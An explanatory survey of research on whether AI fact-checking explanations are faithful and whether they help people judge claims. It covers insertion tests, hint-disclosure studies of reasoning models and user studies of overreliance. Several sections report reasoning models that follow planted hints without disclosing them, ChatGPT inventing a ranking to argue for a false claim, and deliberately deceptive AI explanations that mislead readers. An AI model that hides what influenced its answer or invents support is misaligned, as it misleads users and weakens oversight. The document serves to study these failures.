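To test whether an explanation discloses what influenced the verdict, researchers need to know at least one influence. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) create one in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* by inserting a word or short phrase into the input. If the prediction changes and the explanation does not mention the insertion, the explanation fails the test.

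In one of their examples, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered *neutral*, meaning that the description neither supported nor contradicted the statement. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model reasonably changed its answer to *contradiction*. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the colour.

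A tester might insert "officially" into the running claim to make "Guatemala has officially won a Nobel Prize". The original verdict is *supported*, and the outputs in this example are invented.

| New verdict | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Any | No result, because the word did not change the verdict |
| Refuted | "Officially, the prize went to Asturias and not to his country." | Pass |
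| Refuted | "The evidence does not mention a Nobel Prize." | Fail |
| Refuted | "Nobel's will leaves the prizes to individuals." | Fail if a program looks only for the word, although the explanation may reflect its meaning |

The second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model makes the same prediction. In another example, a model answered *neutral* and explained that "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the new input, it answered that the first entailed the second, which contradicted its explanation.

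For the Guatemala claim, the explanation might be "Miguel Ángel Asturias was Guatemalan and received the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1967." The tester would replace all the evidence with that sentence and run the model again. If the verdict changed to *not enough information*, the stated reason was not enough for the model to reach its original verdict. If the verdict stayed *supported*, the explanation would pass. As with the sufficiency score, a model that relied on parametric knowledge would also pass.

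Atanasova and colleagues applied both tests to small models trained to explain their answers. The table gives the range across four ways of arranging the prediction and the explanation.

| Task | Insertions that changed the answer but were missing from the explanation | Test items with at least one such insertion | Test items that failed after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 49–58% | 31–37% | 8–10% |
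| Choosing an answer by common sense | 82–88% | 49–59% | Not tested |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 74–84% | 43–52% | 23–40% |

The researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the sentence pairs, so the failure rate among those they tested was about 17% to 24%. No arrangement was consistently the most faithful. Models that explained without being given the predicted label did slightly worse in most cases, which is further evidence against relying on the order of writing.

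An explanation that fails the insertion test may still be partly correct. The verdict may have depended on several factors, of which the explanation mentioned a different one, or the inserted word may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input. The test is also easy to pass, because a model that repeats its whole input will always mention the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that did not change the verdict. If 10 of 100 inserted words change the verdict, an explanation method that names 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 is informative, whereas one that names all 100 is not, even though it scores higher on the original test. The weak correlations reported for CLUE come from a test of this kind.

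Across 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models within a family were better at identifying the words that affected their answers. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that the reasoning of larger models was less faithful on most of their tasks. The results are compatible because Lanham and colleagues measured how much the written reasoning influenced the answer. A larger model's answers may depend less on its written reasoning even if its explanations identify the reasons for those answers more accurately.

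A model can also generate the test itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to make a small edit to an input that would reverse their own answer, then ran the models on the edited text. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Prompting the models to identify their main reason first made the explanations more plausible, because the models edited words that people also considered important, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the answer less often.

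### Whether reasoning models disclose a hint

Recent models trained to reason at length usually write out a long chain of thought before giving the user a shorter answer. Researchers test whether these models disclose what influenced their answers by planting a hint in the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models followed misleading cues, such as an answer from a supposed expert, without mentioning them. Young also describes a 2025 study in which, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

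Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the thinking text acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7% of the texts did, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of hint also mattered:

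| Hint | Disclosed in the thinking text |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how the texts are judged. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. A text can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer, which may explain much of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is far above the 39% from 2025, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

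A rougher keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses the same experiment and reports that in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, an acknowledgement appeared only in the thinking text. Part of this gap may arise because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short.

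The percentages do not carry over to fact-checking, where the task is different and the influences are rarely so artificial. But fact-checking prompts can contain close equivalents of the hints, such as a user's opinion, an earlier verdict from the same conversation, or a search result in which a professional has already rated the claim. Following the professional's rating may be sensible, but readers should know that the system did so instead of weighing the evidence itself. The difference between the thinking text and the final answer also matters, because a published justification corresponds to the final answer.

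*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closer to fact-checking by testing how models judge sources. Four models, including versions of Claude and Qwen, treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like sources with valid ones. Letting the models reason first did not correct this. In such a case, the reasoning might accurately describe a source's apparently careful methods without showing that the model had missed the impossible statistics.

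### When an undisclosed hint works through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. A short text cannot list every influence, so the omission may make it incomplete instead of false. They also measure how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let *x* be the prompt without the hint and *x*<sub>*h*</sub> the prompt with it, and let *c* and *c*<sub>*h*</sub> be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

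direct effect = *p*(*x*<sub>*h*</sub>, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*<sub>*h*</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The first formula adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The second removes the hint but keeps the reasoning it produced. For the fact-checker's note about Guatemala, the invented figures might be:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of *refuted* |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.10 |
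| With the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.70 |

The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.60. Most of the note's influence therefore passes through the reasoning about Nobel's will, even if that reasoning never mentions the note.

In tests on three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint came with reasoning that did not disclose the hint. Yet for the hint about a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions. The judge used to detect disclosures made many errors, but checks on texts containing none of the hint's words led to the same conclusions.

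Zaman and Srivastava also generated the reasoning repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, although repetition hardly helped the small models disclose the other kinds of hint. The researchers take the increase as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. That is a reasonable description of the model, but a reader of a fact-check usually sees only one justification, so a disclosure in one of the other 15 doesn't help them.

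Repeated runs are still useful to a tester because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, one run cannot establish whether a model's explanation is faithful. Another approach is to examine the model's internal states. VERITAS, the method in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), compares these states with selected words from the model's reasoning and follows how the match develops. On two benchmarks, it detected unfaithful reasoning better than the methods it was compared with. However, it needs access to the internal states, which companies seldom give to users. The paper also recommends treating VERITAS's output as a diagnostic aid and not as the true explanation.

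### FAX: testing each statement in an explanation

Developers can also use such tests to correct an explanation before anyone reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, describe FAX, in which a language model explains the decisions of another model. FAX works as follows:

1. The language model drafts an explanation with the help of standard tools, such as SHAP.
2. It splits the draft into statements about the other model's behaviour and picks out those with weak support.
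3. For each of these, it plans up to three tests whose results could contradict the statement.
4. It changes the input, runs the other model and compares the new decision with the prediction.
5. It keeps statements that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those that remain unclear.

The main experiment used Crafter, a computer game where the player gathers materials and makes tools. Suppose the draft explanation is that a model made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the explanation is probably wrong.

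Each explanation was scored by having a language model use it to make five predictions about what the game-playing model would do in altered scenes. On average, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Without the tests, FAX's accuracy was 17%, and asking the model that wrote the explanation to reflect on its draft raised this only to 18%. The improvement therefore came from running the game-playing model, since rewriting alone barely helped. But more than half of the predictions were still wrong, and FAX used about two and a half times as much text as the version without tests.

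Kim and colleagues also tested FAX on data about loans, diabetes and reoffending, but not on fact-checking, and no people took part in the evaluation. To adapt it, a developer would first have to turn statements about the world into statements about the model. "Asturias was Guatemalan" may be perfectly grounded, but running the fact-checking model cannot test it. "The verdict depends on the sentence about Asturias's nationality" can be tested. With Asturias as the only laureate in the evidence, the checks might be:

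| Statement about the verdict *supported* | Change to the input | Result that would contradict the statement |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on Asturias's nationality | Replace "Guatemalan" with "Honduran" | The verdict stays *supported* |
| It depends on his Nobel Prize | Replace the prize with a different award | The verdict stays *supported* |
| It does not depend on the fact-checker's note | Remove the note | The verdict changes |

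A model that also had information about Menchú could give the same verdict in the first two tests, and FAX should then remove the statement that the verdict depends on Asturias. The third test would reveal the note's influence only if the draft mentioned it. FAX checks what an explanation contains, so a developer looking for undisclosed influences still has to think of them and change them separately.

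## Finding out whether explanations help people judge claims

An explanation can be grounded and faithful and still not help anyone. Sun treats *utility*, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate property. In fact-checking, the goal is usually to judge the claim correctly or to notice that the system has judged it wrongly.

### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

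*Show Me the Work* reports interviews with 10 fact-checking professionals from five continents. Nine mentioned replicability, meaning that someone else should be able to repeat the check. Some therefore avoided paid tools, which their readers could not use.

The interviewees described what a useful explanation would contain. One wanted a tool to state that it had searched all of a person's tweets from the past 12 months and to list the keywords it had used to narrow them down. Another wanted timestamps and screenshots of the moments in a video that suggested manipulation. A third said that a certainty of 70% would make him more sceptical unless it came with a reason, for example that the data came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Fact-checkers contact experts when evidence is missing, so the paper recommends that tools identify the missing information.

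An invented explanation that meets most of these requests for "Guatemala has won a Nobel Prize" might be:

> A search of the Nobel site for "Guatemala" and "Guatemalan" found Rigoberta Menchú's page (Peace Prize, 1992) and Österling's speech about Miguel Ángel Asturias (Literature, 1967). Both describe the laureate as Guatemalan. No source states whether a citizen's prize counts as the country's, so the verdict *supported* depends on the assumption that it does.

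A language model could write this explanation without having run either search. One interviewee worried about a tool "hallucinating the methodology", while others would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if the tool worked differently. Software that logs each search as it happens would make it possible to check whether the explanation's first two sentences describe what the tool did, but not the last.

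### An experiment with the evidence one click away

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. A study can measure it only if some of the advice is wrong, so the ExFaKT crowd study, which used only true claims, could not measure it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers varied whether the certainty was above or below 50%. Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

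One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, produced with CLUE, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

| Measure | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
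| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Reported using the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Reported using the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions, right or wrong. In every group, the first row is 37 to 39 points higher than the second, so people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well with and without an explanation. The certainty figure had a clearer effect, as people used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

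Evidence was the most used source of information, and only three of the 208 people never opened any. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since far fewer people opened all of it when they had an explanation. Overreliance did not increase significantly, but the study could easily have missed a small increase because it only had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect and each person saw only four wrong verdicts.

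Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people assess the AI critically. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without that access.

The uncertainty explanations also fell short of what the fact-checker who disliked bare percentages had asked for. The researchers had withheld the names of the sources, so the explanations could not include warnings about unreliable ones. Some of the reasons given for doubt were weak. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as was invested in building it, the model's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty. One reason for doubt was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, but this is only a similarity of wording. A reader might also take "31% certain that it is false" to mean that the claim is probably true. One participant called some of these explanations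 "very contradictory and confused".

### Studies in which explanations misled people

Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, used ten Wikipedia passages about each claim to reach a verdict and explain it. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

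| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people were less accurate with its explanation (35%) than with no help (49%). This 14-point drop is the best estimate of the harm because it compares people on the same claims, which were harder than average even for those who had no help.

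The paired explanations removed this harm, but they lowered accuracy where ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could also argue well for the wrong side. For example, Joe Torre ranked fifth in career wins among baseball managers, but ChatGPT made up a third-place ranking to support a false claim that he was third. All the figures in the last column are rough because they are based on only 16 people in each group and about 70 judgments of claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

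A larger study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem. It asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third had only a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. For some wrong answers, the model did not follow its prompt and explained why the answer was wrong.

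| Measure | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy on all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the information (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

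The calculated row follows from the two above it. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and 30% of the answers were wrong, then:

*w* = ½ + (acceptance − accuracy)/0.6

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people given explanations were significantly worse at catching errors. They accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong ones they accepted.

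Explanations meant to deceive can do more harm. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested 1,192 people, about half of them on news headlines. On a five-point scale, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The effect was weaker when the explanation did not logically support the label. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. But the researchers had selected the most coherent explanations, and participants saw no evidence to compare them with.

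Even honest fact-checks from a system that seldom accepts false claims can harm readers' judgment. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines study finds*, reports that trust in some true headlines fell, while belief in some dubious ones rose.

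### Why the results differ

Access to the evidence probably explains part of the difference. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given explanations could not see the article, and they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, people who saw verdict explanations could open the documents, and they used 39% of the wrong predictions. How easily people can reach the evidence also matters. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, at most 28% of people followed links to outside sources.

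Seeing the evidence is not always enough, however. When Si and colleagues showed people the passages next to the explanation, they still judged only 43% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. Each claim came with about 1,900 words to read. Based on the published rates, more than a quarter of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts were on claims for which the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, so careful reading could not have corrected all of them.

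The answer options also affect measured overreliance. If people can only answer true or false, those who have no idea will follow wrong advice about half the time. With an option to do more research, they don't have to guess, so the same uncertainty produces less measured overreliance. But participants with this option also declined to use more than a quarter of the correct predictions.

Warren and colleagues introduced that option after a trial in which a few volunteers answered true or false with no time limit. The volunteers read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to direct more attention to the AI's output. The time limit may have had little effect, since the whole study took 30 minutes on average. A shorter limit might well have led people to read the explanation and skip the documents.

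Source names could help readers weigh a document by showing whether it comes from a health ministry or an anonymous blog, but readers may also trust a familiar name without opening the document. When the names were withheld, some participants took statistics as a sign of a reputable source, a habit that would be easy to exploit.

The studies also used different claims. Si and colleagues used claims that people had written to deceive. Warren and colleagues replaced claims that were vague, familiar or hard to understand, and their explanations quoted specific parts of the evidence, which may have made errors easier to spot. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most.

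### Why ratings of helpfulness and trust are not enough

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult maths and science problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. One group read explanations that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had written afterwards to defend the answers. Another group read R1's reasoning. Participants then rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

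Raters found 83% of V3's explanations helpful, compared with 56.5% of R1's own reasoning texts. But R1 had produced the answers and V3 had no record of how, so the ratings measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The ratings did not match accuracy either. People who read V3's explanations accepted 58% of the wrong answers, the highest rate of any group. The rate was 54% with no explanation and 47% with arguments for and against the answer. Each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could explain these differences. The study by Irons and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the group that gave the highest ratings for usefulness and trust in the AI was also clearly the worst at finding errors.

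Trust is desirable only when the system is reliable. A higher trust score may mean that people have recognised a reliable system, or that they have stopped checking an unreliable one. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups. These cannot be right if the overall correlation is positive and the groups had similar averages. They average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they probably describe use of evidence instead.

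Self-reported confidence is no more dependable. In the study by Irons and colleagues, all three groups reported almost the same confidence, although they differed greatly in how well they detected errors. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, by contrast, people were less confident when a wrong label from a language model had misled them.

### A study for a new system

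A developer who wants to know whether a system's justifications help should randomly assign people to several versions of it. The running claim is too ambiguous to be a good test item. "Guatemala has won two Nobel Prizes, both for literature" is better, since Menchú's page shows that it is false. Suppose the system wrongly returns *supported*, with the invented justification "Asturias and Menchú, both Guatemalan writers, are Nobel laureates." The groups would see:

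| Group | Pages on Asturias and Menchú | Verdict *supported* | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | No | No | No |
| Evidence only | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence and verdict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full system without evidence | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the full system with evidence and verdict isolates the effect of the justification. Comparing it with the last group shows whether access to the pages reduces overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* could not test. The evidence-only group shows whether people need the system's verdict at all or would do as well with a good search tool. The study could then run as follows:

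1. Collect true and false claims that the system has judged, including many it got wrong in both directions. Use its real errors, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot.
2. Have at least two people check every correct answer. A published example from Danry and colleagues treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact bright orange.
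3. Recruit the people who will use the system. *Show Me the Work* cites a study in which written explanations helped lay people recognise false information but did not help journalists.
4. Let participants answer *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*, and give a small bonus for each right answer, as Palod and colleagues did. Record the time taken and which pages they open.
5. Choose accuracy as the main outcome before collecting data, and report it separately for claims on which the system was right and wrong. Ratings of helpfulness and trust can be secondary outcomes.
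6. Include enough wrong verdicts. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30% takes about 360 independent judgments per group, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. Judgments by the same person or about the same claim are not independent, so a real study needs more, spread over many claims.

A study needs more wrong verdicts than a good system would produce, so its raw average can make explanations look worse than they would be in practice. If *e* is the system's real error rate, and *A*<sub>right</sub> and *A*<sub>wrong</sub> are people's accuracies when the system is right and wrong, the expected accuracy is:

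*A* = (1 − *e*) × *A*<sub>right</sub> + *e* × *A*<sub>wrong</sub>

With the figures from Si and colleagues, the share of claims people judge correctly is 0.87 − 0.52*e* with explanations and 0.79 − 0.25*e* with passages alone, where *e* is the error rate of the explanations. People would therefore be right more often with explanations when *e* is below about 0.30, and more often with passages alone when it is above that. Paired explanations and a single explanation give equal accuracy when *e* is 0.40.

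These calculations assume that people treat each verdict the same way however often the system fails. They may check less as errors become rarer, so the developer should repeat the study with a realistic error rate. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, so a newsroom that would rather miss ten true claims than publish one false one should weight the errors differently before it compares the versions.
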